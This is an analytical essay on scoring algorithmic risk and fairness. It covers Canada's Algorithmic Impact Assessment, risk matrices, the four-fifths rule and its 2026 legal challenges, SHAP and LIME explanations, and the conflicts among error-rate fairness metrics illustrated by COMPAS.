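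The department used an earlier version of the form, on which the system scored 30 points and was rated Level I. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2024 rules set the maximum score at 126 points.

| Area | Points scored | Maximum in 2024 | Where the points came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 2 | 27 | Service would be slow without the system |
| System | 0 | 0 | |
| Algorithm | 0 | 6 | |
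| Decision | 1 | 7 | Social assistance |
| Impact | 9 | 42 | Partial automation (2) and seven mildest answers (1 each) |
| Data | 18 | 44 | Personal information (4), multiple sources (4), links to other IT systems (4), other answers (6) |
| Total | 30 | 126 | |

About 12 of the 30 points came from what appear to be the mildest answers, such as "little to no impact" on health, which still add a point or two each. Of the other 18 points, 15 came from the data questions. The score therefore reflects the department's databases much more than what happens to claimants.

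The result was also close to the Level II boundary. The system scored 30 of 126 points (23.8%), and 33 points (26.2%) would have put it clearly at Level II. A score of 32 (25.4%) falls between the published bands. Three of the data questions were worth four points each, so a different answer to one of them could change the score by more than the three points separating the system from Level II.

The department's answer to one of those questions conflicts with another of its answers. It said that the system would interface with other IT systems, which added four risk points, but also that the information stayed within a closed system with no connection to any other system, which added one mitigation point. Officials may have taken "closed" to mean closed to outsiders, but the question's wording rules out that reading. The form accepted both answers and counted the points for each. Correcting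 the first answer would lower the risk score to 26, while correcting the second would lower the mitigation score from 29 to 28. The system would stay at Level I in either case, and the mitigation score would still be well below the 37 points needed for the deduction.

The rating of economic impact is harder to defend. The department chose "little to no impact" and explained that the model identifies claims with no change at a rate of 90%. The worst case it described was a claimant who was owed a higher benefit but whose claim the model classed as unchanged. If the 90% means the share of claims marked "no change" that are in fact unchanged, 10,000 closed claims would include 1,000 with the wrong benefit rate. The assessment gives no figure for how many of those claimants would be underpaid, or by how much.

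The department had some protection against such errors, because officers check a random sample of closed cases and recalculate a benefit if the claimant inquires. But a claimant who doesn't know the benefit is too low has little reason to inquire, and Level I required no notice about the system. Level II would have meant a plain-language notice and a peer review, which the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires from Level II upwards. Peer reviewers use the Government of Canada's *Complete the review checklist*, which includes a question about whether errors in the answers point to a different impact level, but Level I required no peer review.

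### Reflective scores and additive indices

A total can represent two different things. A reflective score is based on the idea that one underlying quantity influences all the answers. On a vocabulary test, for example, people who know more words get more items right, so those who get one item right tend to get others right too, and a test developer can replace ten of fifty words without changing what the test measures. Correlation between the items is therefore important evidence, and an item unrelated to the others probably measures something else.

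The components of an additive index make up the quantity it measures. A consumer price index, for example, combines bread prices, rents and bus fares. These prices don't have to rise together, and leaving out rent would change what the index measures, so correlation between the components is poor evidence for or against the index. Its designers have to show that the components cover the subject and that the weights are right. Statisticians usually take the weights for a price index from household spending data, so rent counts for more than bread because households spend more on it.

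Canada's impact score is an additive index. A system with permanent effects on people's lives may have one data source or twenty, so a weak correlation between the impact and data areas would not be a fault. The weights are a bigger problem. A price index can weight items by household spending, but risk has no obvious equivalent. In the employment insurance assessment, links to other IT systems added four points, as much as four of the mildest impact ratings. If each step on the four-option impact scale adds one point, going from "little to no impact" to "very high impact" on people's rights adds only three.

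Addition also lets a low score in one area make up for a high score in another. This makes less sense for harm than for prices, where a household that saves £50 on rent can spend it on food. Well-organised data do nothing for a refugee whom an immigration system wrongly turns away. One alternative would be a minimum level, so that any system with irreversible and very high impacts on people's rights started at Level III whatever its total. But officials would then have a strong reason to avoid the answer that triggered the minimum.

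The Secretariat would need evidence about whole systems, as well as single questions, to support the present weights. It could give experts descriptions of completed projects without the scores, ask them to rank the systems by how strict the safeguards should be, and compare their ranking with the official one. If the experts consistently ranked a low-scoring system near the top, the Secretariat could use the disagreement to identify which weights to examine.

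The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has changed its description of the levels to better match how the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) calculates them. Its 2024 rules distinguished the levels by how reversible and how long-lasting the effects of a decision were. Later that year, its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed adding the system's context, technology and data, so that the descriptions would "more accurately reflect the assessment areas in the AIA". The current rules also mention context and data. But the levels still have names such as "high impact", and a reader could easily assume that a Level III system has worse effects on people than a Level II system, when it may only have more complicated data.

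### Likelihood-times-severity grids

Many organisations score risks on a grid instead. An assessor rates how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, then multiplies the two ratings or looks them up in a coloured table. This seems closer to the ordinary meaning of risk, since a severe harm that is almost impossible may deserve less attention than a moderate one that happens every week. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that these grids can give the same rating to very different risks and even rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

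A small example shows both problems. Suppose an agency rates likelihood as 1 if it is below 10%, 2 if it is 10% to 50%, and 3 if it is above 50%. It rates severity as 1 if an error would affect fewer than 100 people, 2 if it would affect 100 to 1,000, and 3 if it would affect more than 1,000. The grid score is the product of the two ratings. The expected number of people affected is the actual likelihood multiplied by the actual number of people an error would affect.

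| System | Likelihood of the error | People affected if it happens | Grid score | Expected number affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 110 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 13.2 |
| B | 9% | 5,000 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 450 |
| C | 45% | 900 | 2 × 2 = 4 | 405 |

Systems A and C have the same score, although C's expected harm is about 31 times A's. System A also scores higher than B, although B's expected harm is 34 times A's. Other measures of risk can also be reasonable, since people may worry more about a small chance of a disaster than about frequent minor errors. That concern would be a reason to rank B even further above A than expected harm does.

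The order also depends on the numbers the agency happened to choose as labels. If it labelled the three severity bands 1, 3 and 10 instead, System A would score 6 and System B would score 10, even though neither system had changed. The ratings 1, 2 and 3 only put the bands in order, but multiplying them treats a "3" as exactly three times as bad as a "1".

Cox found that grids can do worse than random choice when the more severe harms are also the less likely ones. Suppose that likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, and a grid counts anything above 0.5 as high. It rates a hazard as medium if one of the two is high and as low if neither is. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 gets a medium rating, and its expected harm is 0.065. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 gets a low rating, although its expected harm is 0.14, more than twice as much.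 An agency that followed these ratings would deal with the wrong hazard first. The more severe harms from AI systems are plausibly also the less likely ones, since small errors may be common and disasters rare. Cox advised using grids with caution and carefully explaining the judgements built into them.

Canada's form avoids the multiplication problem because it adds points and has no separate likelihood rating for each harm, but officials then have to combine likelihood and severity in their heads. In the version used for the employment insurance system, they had to state what the impact of a decision "will likely be", whereas the 2025 wording covers impacts that a decision "could have". Closing an unnecessary recalculation will likely have no effect on most claimants, but it could cost a claimant money they are owed. The same system could therefore deserve a higher rating under the newer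 wording, even with the same error rate and size of errors.

### The case for the Canadian tool

Supporters of the tool could reply that it was never meant to measure risk precisely. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an early proposal by Corriveau, a government lawyer on assignment at the Treasury Board, described an impact assessment as a way to analyse the possible consequences of an initiative and recommend how to deploy it. A questionnaire can be useful for that purpose even if its total is crude. It can also be quick to complete, taking at least 35 minutes according to the introduction to version 0.10.0 of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. A full study of every small automation project would cost far more and might never happen.

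Some evidence supports the argument that impact questionnaires are useful because they prompt reflection. Students in Johnson and Heidari's study noticed new concerns after filling one in, including students whose form produced no score. But if reflection were the main purpose, Canada could keep the questions and drop the points. A form also can't guarantee much reflection. The employment insurance assessment contains the same passage about reducing the backlog seven times, including three times as the explanation for an impact answer. Reducing a backlog may be a good reason to build the system, but it does not explain why an error would have little effect on a claimant's rights.

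Because the rules are public, anyone can inspect them, find the extreme cases, object to a weight and notice contradictions like the one about the closed system. This would be much harder with a secret formula. But publishing a weight doesn't make it right, so someone still has to compare it with evidence and change it if necessary.

The government revises the tool. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) calls for a review of the directive every two years. The questionnaire is now almost twice as long as the earlier *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, which had around 57 questions. Some of the additions fill important gaps. For example, the 2025 wording includes a rating for the impact on people whom a system wrongly includes or overlooks, which is the danger an underpaid claimant faces.

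Revision has not solved the weighting problem. The maximum raw score rose from 126 under the 2024 rules to 169 under the current ones, but only 11 of the 43 added points went to decision and impact. The two areas' combined share fell from 38.9% to 35.5%. Under the 2024 rules, as under the current ones, full marks in only those two areas would have produced Level II, and full marks in everything else would have produced Level III. Adding questions to the other areas makes the form more comprehensive but reduces the share of the score that reflects the severity of the harm.

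The strongest practical argument for the levels is that they allow duties to increase with risk. The Treasury Board official Dawn Hall told Kaye that the score was an important way to match the strictness of the requirements to the risk. A government that automates everything from air-cargo screening to benefit claims needs some way to decide where to send its reviewers. A rough index may do this better than officials' unaided impressions, though nobody has shown that it does. A department can learn from the questions whatever its total, but its duties depend on the total, so the level most needs to be right when it is used to set duties.

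Other rules limit the damage from a wrong level. At every level, departments must consult their lawyers, test and monitor the results, and offer clients a way to challenge decisions. But these duties make the mitigation score less convincing, because a department can earn part of its 15% deduction by meeting them. The employment insurance system, for example, earned two mitigation points for having a recourse process that the directive required.

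The 2024 review proposed extending two further duties to Level I. Departments would have to tell clients about every automated decision system, and a senior official would have to approve each one. The duties for a system that scored 30 points would then be closer to those for one that scored 33, and fewer protections would depend on untested weights. Peer review would still start at Level II.

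## The four-fifths rule and explanation scores in government toolkits

Canada's form relies on officials' own ratings of a system. A fairness metric avoids that weakness because an auditor computes it from records of what the system did. The best-known cut-off for such a metric is the four-fifths rule, which US agencies wrote in 1978 to help them decide which hiring tests to examine. Software developers later adopted it as a general measure of whether an algorithm is fair.

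### The rule's place in US employment law

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination in employment, but employers were unsure how it applied to tests that screened out more Black than white applicants without being designed to. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered Duke Power's requirement of a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to job performance, and both held back Black applicants and employees. The Court ruled that such requirements could be illegal even if the employer had not meant to discriminate, a principle known as disparate-impact liability.

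Federal agencies at first had different guidelines on hiring tests. In 1978 four of them, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), agreed on the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, trace the four-fifths rule to this document. An agency calculates the impact ratio by dividing a group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

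A low ratio starts an inquiry in which the employer has to show that the selection procedure is valid. The Guidelines accept three kinds of evidence, and a Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), quotes their definitions. Criterion-related validity, which covers what Cronbach and Meehl called predictive and concurrent validity, requires data linking the procedure to important parts of work behaviour. Content validity requires the procedure to be representative of important aspects of the job, as a typing test is for a typist. Construct validity requires the procedure to measure a characteristic that matters for success in the job.

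The agencies do not require a validity study if a test has no adverse impact. A test unrelated to the job can therefore go unexamined as long as every group passes it at a similar rate.

The agencies never meant 0.8 to be a strict boundary. Under the Guidelines, a smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. An employer that works hard to attract minority applicants may also end up with a lower selection rate for them, because the pool may become larger and more mixed.

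Courts use their own three-step procedure. The worker must first show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparity, though Raghavan and Kim note that very few cases succeed this way. At the first step, judges mostly rely on tests of statistical significance. A ratio below 0.8 is only sometimes enough, and a higher ratio does not clear the employer.

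### The Guidelines in 2026

The Guidelines may soon disappear. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give lower priority to disparate-impact claims, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Guidelines, though still in effect, were unconstitutional. The Office of Personnel Management removed references to them from federal hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

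The EEOC plans to rescind the Guidelines, one of ten planned actions listed in the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. No final rule had been reported by early December, so the Guidelines appear to remain in force for private employers. Workers could still sue if the Guidelines were rescinded. The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the Justice Department's opinion neither amends the Civil Rights Act nor ends private claims or claims under state law.

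Much of the dispute is about validation. The Office of Legal Counsel counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for criterion-related validity, 19 for content validity and 25 for construct validity, and argued that employers should not have to meet them. It said that aptitude tests and similar requirements should be presumed related to the job, and that only irrational or arbitrary practices should create liability. It also argued that the threat of a lawsuit pushes employers to make decisions based on race. Its main example is New Haven's fire department, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better. The Supreme Court later held that this was illegal.

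Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026). She argues that any screening device should be judged by whether it "actually measure[s] what the job requires", and that this question is more urgent with AI screeners because they can reject qualified people for reasons that not even the employer can explain.

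The two sides disagree about who should have to produce the evidence. Validation is expensive, as the Office of Legal Counsel says, and an employer with a sensible test may resent having to prove it. But the employer chose the test and has data on how its employees perform, which a rejected applicant lacks. Presuming that tests are job-related also assumes what a validity study is supposed to test, and that assumption is weaker for a new AI product than for a test with decades of research behind it.

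### Three ways the ratio can mislead

If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.60, well below the 0.80 cut-off. Giving one man's job to a woman would have raised it to 1. Choosing the eight hires at random would have produced an even split 35% of the time and a gap at least this large, in favor of either sex, the other 65%. The 65% is the p-value from Fisher's exact test, one of the tests that courts use, and it means the sample is far too small to suggest anything about the employer.

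Now suppose that a large company's software passes 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women. The ratio is 0.84, so the software passes. To see whether chance could explain the difference, a statistician can divide it by its standard error, which is the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large:

*z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]*

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two selection rates, *p* is the rate for both groups together, and *n₁* and *n₂* are the numbers of applicants. With *p* = 0.46, the standard error is about 0.007 and *z* is about 11.3. By convention, a *z* above 1.96 is statistically significant at the 5% level, so chance is not a believable explanation for the difference. If women had passed at the same rate as men, 800 more of them would have passed.

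In the third case, a benefits agency accepts 99% of claims from one group and 96% from another. The ratio of acceptance rates is 0.97, close to 1, but the rejection rates are 1% and 4%, so claims from the second group are four times as likely to be rejected. The rule would allow a much larger gap. If the agency accepted 99% of the first group's claims, it could reject 20.8% of the second group's, almost 21 times the first group's rate, and still meet the 0.8 threshold.

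A related problem is that the ratio depends on how selective the process is. The last two rows of the table use an example from Raghavan and Kim.

| Selection rates | Impact ratio | Under the rule | Fewer selected per 1,000 applicants in the second group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 30% (10 people each) | 0.60 | Adverse impact | 200 |
| 50% and 42% (10,000 people each) | 0.84 | No adverse impact | 80 |
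| 99% and 96% | 0.97 | No adverse impact | 30 |
| 2% and 1.5% | 0.75 | Adverse impact | 5 |
| 90% and 73% | 0.81 | No adverse impact | 170 |

A process that selects 5 fewer people per 1,000 applicants from the second group than from the first fails the four-fifths rule, while one that selects 170 fewer passes. That isn't necessarily wrong, because losing a quarter of one's chances at a highly sought-after job may be serious even though the absolute difference is small. But choosing between a ratio and a difference means deciding which inequality matters, and people who apply the rule automatically haven't made that decision.

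Significance tests solve the first two problems but create another, because their results depend on sample size. With enough data, almost any difference is significant. If there are 100,000 people in each group, rates of 50% and 49.5% give a *z* of about 2.2, which is significant by the usual standard, although few people would think half a percentage point justifies a lawsuit. With little data, a test can miss serious discrimination. Raghavan and Kim compare a firm that hires 30 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women with one that hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women. Both have a ratio of 0.67, and they rightly find the larger firm's disparity more meaningful. Even so, its *z* is only about 1.6, which is short of the usual standard. Courts therefore consider the size of a difference as well as its significance, with no fixed formula for combining the two.

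### From enforcement guideline to software metric

The Guidelines have exceptions for small samples and for significant differences above the cut-off. A line of code that divides one rate by another has no such exceptions. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, traced how computer scientists arrived at that line of code. Their main exhibit is a definition that Feldman and colleagues published in 2015. In this definition, a dataset "has disparate impact" if

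*Pr(C = YES | X = 0) / Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8*

where *C* is the decision, *X* = 1 marks the majority group and *X* = 0 the minority. It resembles the rule closely, but Watkins and colleagues identify several changes:

| | 1978 Guidelines | 2015 definition |
|---|---|---|
| What a low ratio means | Agencies will generally regard it as evidence | It is disparate impact |
| Decisions covered | Employee selection | Any decision with a good and a bad outcome |
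| Groups | Race, sex and ethnic groups | Any characteristic with two values |
| Comparison group | The group with the highest rate | The majority group |

The first change has the greatest legal significance because it turns a reason to investigate into a verdict. The last two can also change the result. Suppose a system selects 50% of white applicants, 70% of a second ethnic group and 30% of a third, and the second and third groups are equally large. The Guidelines compare the other groups with the 70% group, so the ratio is 0.43 for the third group and 0.71 for white applicants. A developer who needs two categories might merge the second and third groups into "non-white". Their combined rate is 50%, the same as the white rate, so the ratio is 1 and no longer shows the third group's disadvantage.

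Watkins and colleagues also noticed that the definition is tied to the favourable outcome. A developer who counts rejections instead gets a different number, as with the benefits agency. The favourable outcome is fairly clear in hiring, but less so in a system that flags people for fraud investigation, where a "positive" prediction is bad for the person flagged.

Popular software spread the new definition. IBM's open-source toolkit AI Fairness 360, for instance, has a function called "disparate impact" that divides the favourable-outcome rate of a group the user labels "unprivileged" by that of a "privileged" group. The term comes from US employment law, but developers can run the function on loan decisions or school admissions in any country. The criticism has had some effect. The user guide to Fairlearn, a similar toolkit that began at Microsoft, now warns that people often misapply the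 four-fifths rule.

Watkins and colleagues go too far when they describe the metric as irrelevant to a legal finding of disparate impact. Raghavan and Kim cite cases in which a ratio below four-fifths was enough to complete the first step. The ratio can therefore contribute to a finding, but it can't replace one. A simple ratio is also acceptable as a description of a dataset, but this one's name and cut-off encourage users to read a legal or moral conclusion into it.

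### The ratio as a target

An investigator applies the rule to decisions an employer has already made, but a developer can also apply it while building a model. Raghavan and Kim describe the usual procedure in hiring software, in which the developer trains a model, compares selection rates across groups, removes the data that contribute to any large difference, and repeats the process until the model passes. Some researchers have automated this with software that searches for the most accurate model whose ratio of selection rates is at least 0.8.

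When a developer selects a model because it passes the four-fifths rule, the ratio no longer works as an independent check. A good score might mean that the developer removed something unfair or just found a way to pass.

The easiest way is to choose the cut-off score. Most hiring models give each applicant a score, and someone has to decide what score is good enough. Suppose there are 100 applicants in each of two groups:

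| Score | Group A | Group B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 or more | 50 | 30 | 0.60 |
| 50 or more | 90 | 80 | 0.89 |

The model fails with a cut-off of 70 and passes with a cut-off of 50. The vendor can report the second result. But if the employer then interviews the 80 highest-ranked people, they will be the 50 from Group A and the 30 from Group B who scored at least 70. The ratio for interviews is then 0.60, even though the screening tool passed. Raghavan and Kim warn that this can happen whenever a ranking influences later decisions. The ratio is even harder to apply to newer tools that summarise a CV or write a paragraph about a candidate, since these don't select anybody.

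A vendor could also improve a model's audit result by choosing the test data, without helping any real applicants. The impact ratio depends on who applies, so a model that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. A vendor that tests a model before anyone uses it has to guess who will apply, and it could raise the ratio by adding well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test data. If the audit also requires a significance test, using a smaller dataset makes a significant difference less likely.

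Sometimes it isn't clear who the applicants are. Raghavan and Kim give the example of software that searches a recruitment platform and recommends ten people for a job nobody has applied for. The vendor could count everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry or everyone with the right qualifications as applicants, and each choice gives a different ratio. A regulator could try to prevent such choices by supplying standard test data, but no single dataset would suit every model, because one that analyses video interviews needs videos and one that scores questionnaires needs questionnaires.

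The ratio also doesn't measure whether the model picks the right people. A model that selects applicants at random will have a ratio close to 1 in a large enough group, and so will one that picks the best 40% of men and a random 40% of women. The second model is unfair to qualified women because it ignores their qualifications, and the women it selects may then perform worse than the men, which would seem to confirm a prejudice. To detect this, an auditor needs data on how people later performed, which selection rates don't include.

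### What the ratio is good for

Raghavan and Kim still think comparing selection rates is a reasonable place to start when assessing decisions an employer has already made, because there is often nothing better. For example, if a model predicts who will stay for two years, the employer can never observe how long the rejected applicants would have stayed, but it can calculate selection rates using all applicants.

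The impact ratio can also reveal a disparity that an accuracy check would miss. Suppose a company's managers have always given women lower performance ratings than they deserved. A model trained on those ratings will also rate women too low, but it will look accurate when an auditor compares its predictions with the ratings. The impact ratio doesn't use the ratings, so it will still reveal the gap, but for the same reason it can't measure the model's accuracy.

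The pressure to reduce disparities can also be useful. Research cited by Raghavan and Kim found that developers can often build several models for the same task that are about equally accurate but produce considerably different disparities. An employer that never compares selection rates has no reason to look for the model with smaller disparities.

For audits before a system goes into use, Raghavan and Kim would keep the comparison of selection rates and also have the developer report how well the model predicts the outcome, whether it predicts equally well for each group, and whether the same score means the same thing for members of different groups. The developer can run these checks at that stage because it has past outcomes to train on. But the checks depend on those outcomes being fair, so Raghavan and Kim also want developers to document how they defined the outcomes and where they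 got them.

They add that passing an audit should not protect a company from later legal claims, because that protection would give the company an incentive to choose the data that produced the best result. They wrote partly in response to New York City's audit requirement, which does allow such claims.

This division of labour is sensible but demanding for auditors. The ratio became popular because anyone can calculate it, whereas the additional checks need outcome data, which vendors control. If a regulator asked for these checks without asking to see the data, the report might be longer but just as easy for vendors to manipulate.

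### Faulty fixes in government tools

Governments have included fairness ratios and explanation scores in their guidance on AI. *Risky Analysis* (2023), written by Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon for the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit research group, compared the recommendations in 18 government tools with research on the recommended methods. It concluded that 38% of the tools, or about seven, contained faulty fixes, meaning unsuitable methods offered as remedies for unfair or opaque AI. Its examples were the four-fifths rule, when applied outside its legal setting, and SHAP and LIME, two methods for explaining a model's output. Six of the 18 tools mentioned SHAP or LIME.

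The review is good evidence that questionable methods had reached official documents, but the percentage is less informative. With only 18 tools, reclassifying one would change the share by more than five percentage points. And if a mention of SHAP or LIME was enough for a tool to count, these two methods would account for six of the seven tools. A handbook that lists SHAP among several techniques for developers to consider is much less worrying than software that calculates a score and presents it as a test of fairness.

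Singapore's government launched AI Verify in 2022 as a toolkit that companies can use to test their own systems. It used SHAP for explanations and drew on AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn for fairness. A company can thus receive a fairness ratio and an explanation score for the same model, but the two measure different things, so neither confirms the other.

### How SHAP and LIME divide up a prediction

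Both methods give each input, or feature, a number for its contribution to a single prediction. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, creates many slightly altered copies of a case and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple formula to those outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. Because the alterations are partly random, two runs can give different explanations of the same decision, which is a failure of reliability.

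SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), is based on a method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. In SHAP the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between this prediction and the average one. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

*φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]*

where *n* is the number of features and the sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not include *i*. The term *v(S)* is the prediction one would expect knowing only the features in *S*. The second bracket is therefore the change in the expected prediction when feature *i* becomes known. The first bracket is a weight, which makes the result an average over all the orders in which the features could become known. With two features there are only two orders, so

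*φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]*

A hypothetical segregated city has equal numbers of Black and white job applicants. Ninety percent of the Black applicants and 10% of the white ones live in the south, and everyone else lives in the north. A model receives each applicant's race and postcode but uses only the postcode. It gives 80 points to anyone from the north and 40 to anyone from the south, so the average score is 60. A Black applicant from the south gets 40, which is 20 points below the average, and the SHAP values have to account for that difference.

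The result depends on what *v* means when only the applicant's race is known. One approach is to keep the race fixed and fill in postcodes from the whole population, as if race and postcode were unrelated, so the expected score is still 60. The other is to fill in postcodes from Black applicants only, 90% of whom live in the south, so the expected score is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 80 = 44.

| | Postcodes from everyone | Postcodes from Black applicants |
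|---|---|---|
| *v*(nothing known) | 60 | 60 |
| *v*(postcode) | 40 | 40 |
| *v*(race) | 60 | 44 |
| *v*(both) | 40 | 40 |
| Contribution of postcode | ½(−20) + ½(−20) = −20 | ½(−20) + ½(−4) = −12 |
| Contribution of race | ½(0) + ½(0) = 0 | ½(−16) + ½(0) = −8 |

Both columns are correct, and both add up to −20, as Shapley values always do. The first describes how the model works, and race contributes nothing because the model never uses it. The second describes what race reveals about the likely score in a segregated city. A report that gave only "race: 0" or only "race: −8" would mislead most readers.

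Each feature's contribution also depends on the comparison group. If the developer explained the same decision by comparing the applicant with others from the south, the average score would be 40 and both features would contribute zero.

### Attributions and discrimination

Suppose applicants need 60 points to get an interview. Then 90% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants get one, an impact ratio of 0.11. The explanation in the first column gives race a contribution of zero for every applicant. A company could truthfully publish that explanation, and it would look reassuring even though the decisions were just as unequal.

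The model does not treat Black applicants differently from white applicants with the same postcode, and it would give exactly the same scores if it had no access to race. A reader could make the opposite mistake here and take race's contribution of −8 in the second column as proof of different treatment.

Attributions can still help an investigator. If a model uses race directly, the first method will usually show it, because changing an applicant's race would change the score. This can expose a plain case of unequal treatment. The method can also help locate the source of a disparity. In the example, the postcode contributes −20 for everyone from the south and +20 for everyone from the north, which averages −16 for Black applicants and +16 for white applicants. This 32-point difference is the whole gap between the two groups' average scores, 44 and 76, so the investigator knows to look into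 the postcode.

To make that comparison, the investigator needs the race of every applicant, which the explanation of one person's score doesn't provide. The explanation also doesn't show whether the employer has a good reason to use postcodes. An ambulance service might need staff who can reach the station within minutes, but an accounting firm probably doesn't. To justify using postcodes, the employer would have to show that where people live is related to how well they do the job. A low impact ratio was originally meant to prompt a request for this kind of evidence.

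## Fairness metrics based on error rates and the records behind them

An auditor who knows what happened after each decision can compare a system's error rates across groups, as well as its selection rates. The common ways of doing this usually conflict with each other, and all of them rely on records that may be wrong.

### Four metrics and one example

Suppose a court uses software to predict which defendants will commit another crime within two years. The software labels each defendant high-risk or low-risk, and the court later finds out who reoffended.

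| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk, reoffended | 40 | 24 |
| High-risk, did not reoffend | 10 | 6 |
| Low-risk, reoffended | 10 | 6 |
| Low-risk, did not reoffend | 40 | 64 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

A false positive is a high-risk label for someone who did not reoffend, and a false negative is a low-risk label for someone who did. An auditor could use these counts to compare the groups in four ways:

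| Metric | What should be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all defendants with a high-risk label | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |
| Equal false positive rates (FPR) | Share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 10/50 = 20% | 6/70 = 8.6% |
| Equal false negative rates (FNR) | Share of reoffenders with a low-risk label | 10/50 = 20% | 6/30 = 20% |
| Predictive parity | Share of high-risk defendants who reoffended, called the positive predictive value (PPV) | 40/50 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |

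The software passes two of these tests and fails two. A high-risk label is correct equally often in both groups, but people in Group A who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to get one as those in the other group who do not reoffend.

Calibration is related to predictive parity but covers every score. At each score on a ten-point scale, for example, people should reoffend at the same rate whatever their group. The court's software is not calibrated, because 20% of the low-risk defendants in Group A reoffended (10 of 50), compared with 8.6% in Group B (6 of 70).

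### Why the metrics conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that if two groups reoffend at different rates, better software could not remove the gap in false positive rates while keeping the PPV and the false negative rate the same for both groups.

To see why, take a group of *N* people and call the share who reoffend *p*, also known as the base rate. The software correctly labels (1 − FNR) × *pN* of them high-risk. With a PPV of 80%, it makes one false positive for every four correct high-risk labels, and in general it makes (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each correct one. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

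*FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)*

For Group A, the false positive rate is 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 0.20. For Group B, it is 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.086. Only the base rates differ between the groups, so they account for the whole gap.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the software never makes a false positive. Otherwise, someone has to decide which inequality to accept. The court could lower Group A's false positive rate to 8.6% and keep the PPV at 80%, but the software would miss about 66% of the reoffenders in Group A instead of 20%. It could also raise Group B's false positive rate to 20% by giving high-risk labels to eight more people in Group B who will not reoffend. This would make both error rates equal across the groups, but it would lower Group B's PPV to 63% and benefit nobody in Group A.

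Chouldechova suggests that unequal PPVs may sometimes be the best choice, and that a court could produce them with a different cut-off score for each group. Two defendants with the same score could then get different labels because of their race, which many people would also consider unfair.

### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict was behind a public argument about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats scores of 5 and above as high-risk:

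| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because those who were not arrested again were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to have had a high-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool had predictive parity. *Response to ProPublica*, from Northpointe's successor equivant, objects that ProPublica's statistics did not account for the different base rates.

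Both sides could be right about the numbers because they measured different things. As Jacobs and Wallach put it, predictive parity means a score has the same meaning for Black and white defendants, while equal error rates mean the two groups experience comparable errors. A judge who has to interpret a score needs it to mean the same thing for everyone, but a defendant who is not going to reoffend has more reason to care about the chance of getting a high score by mistake.

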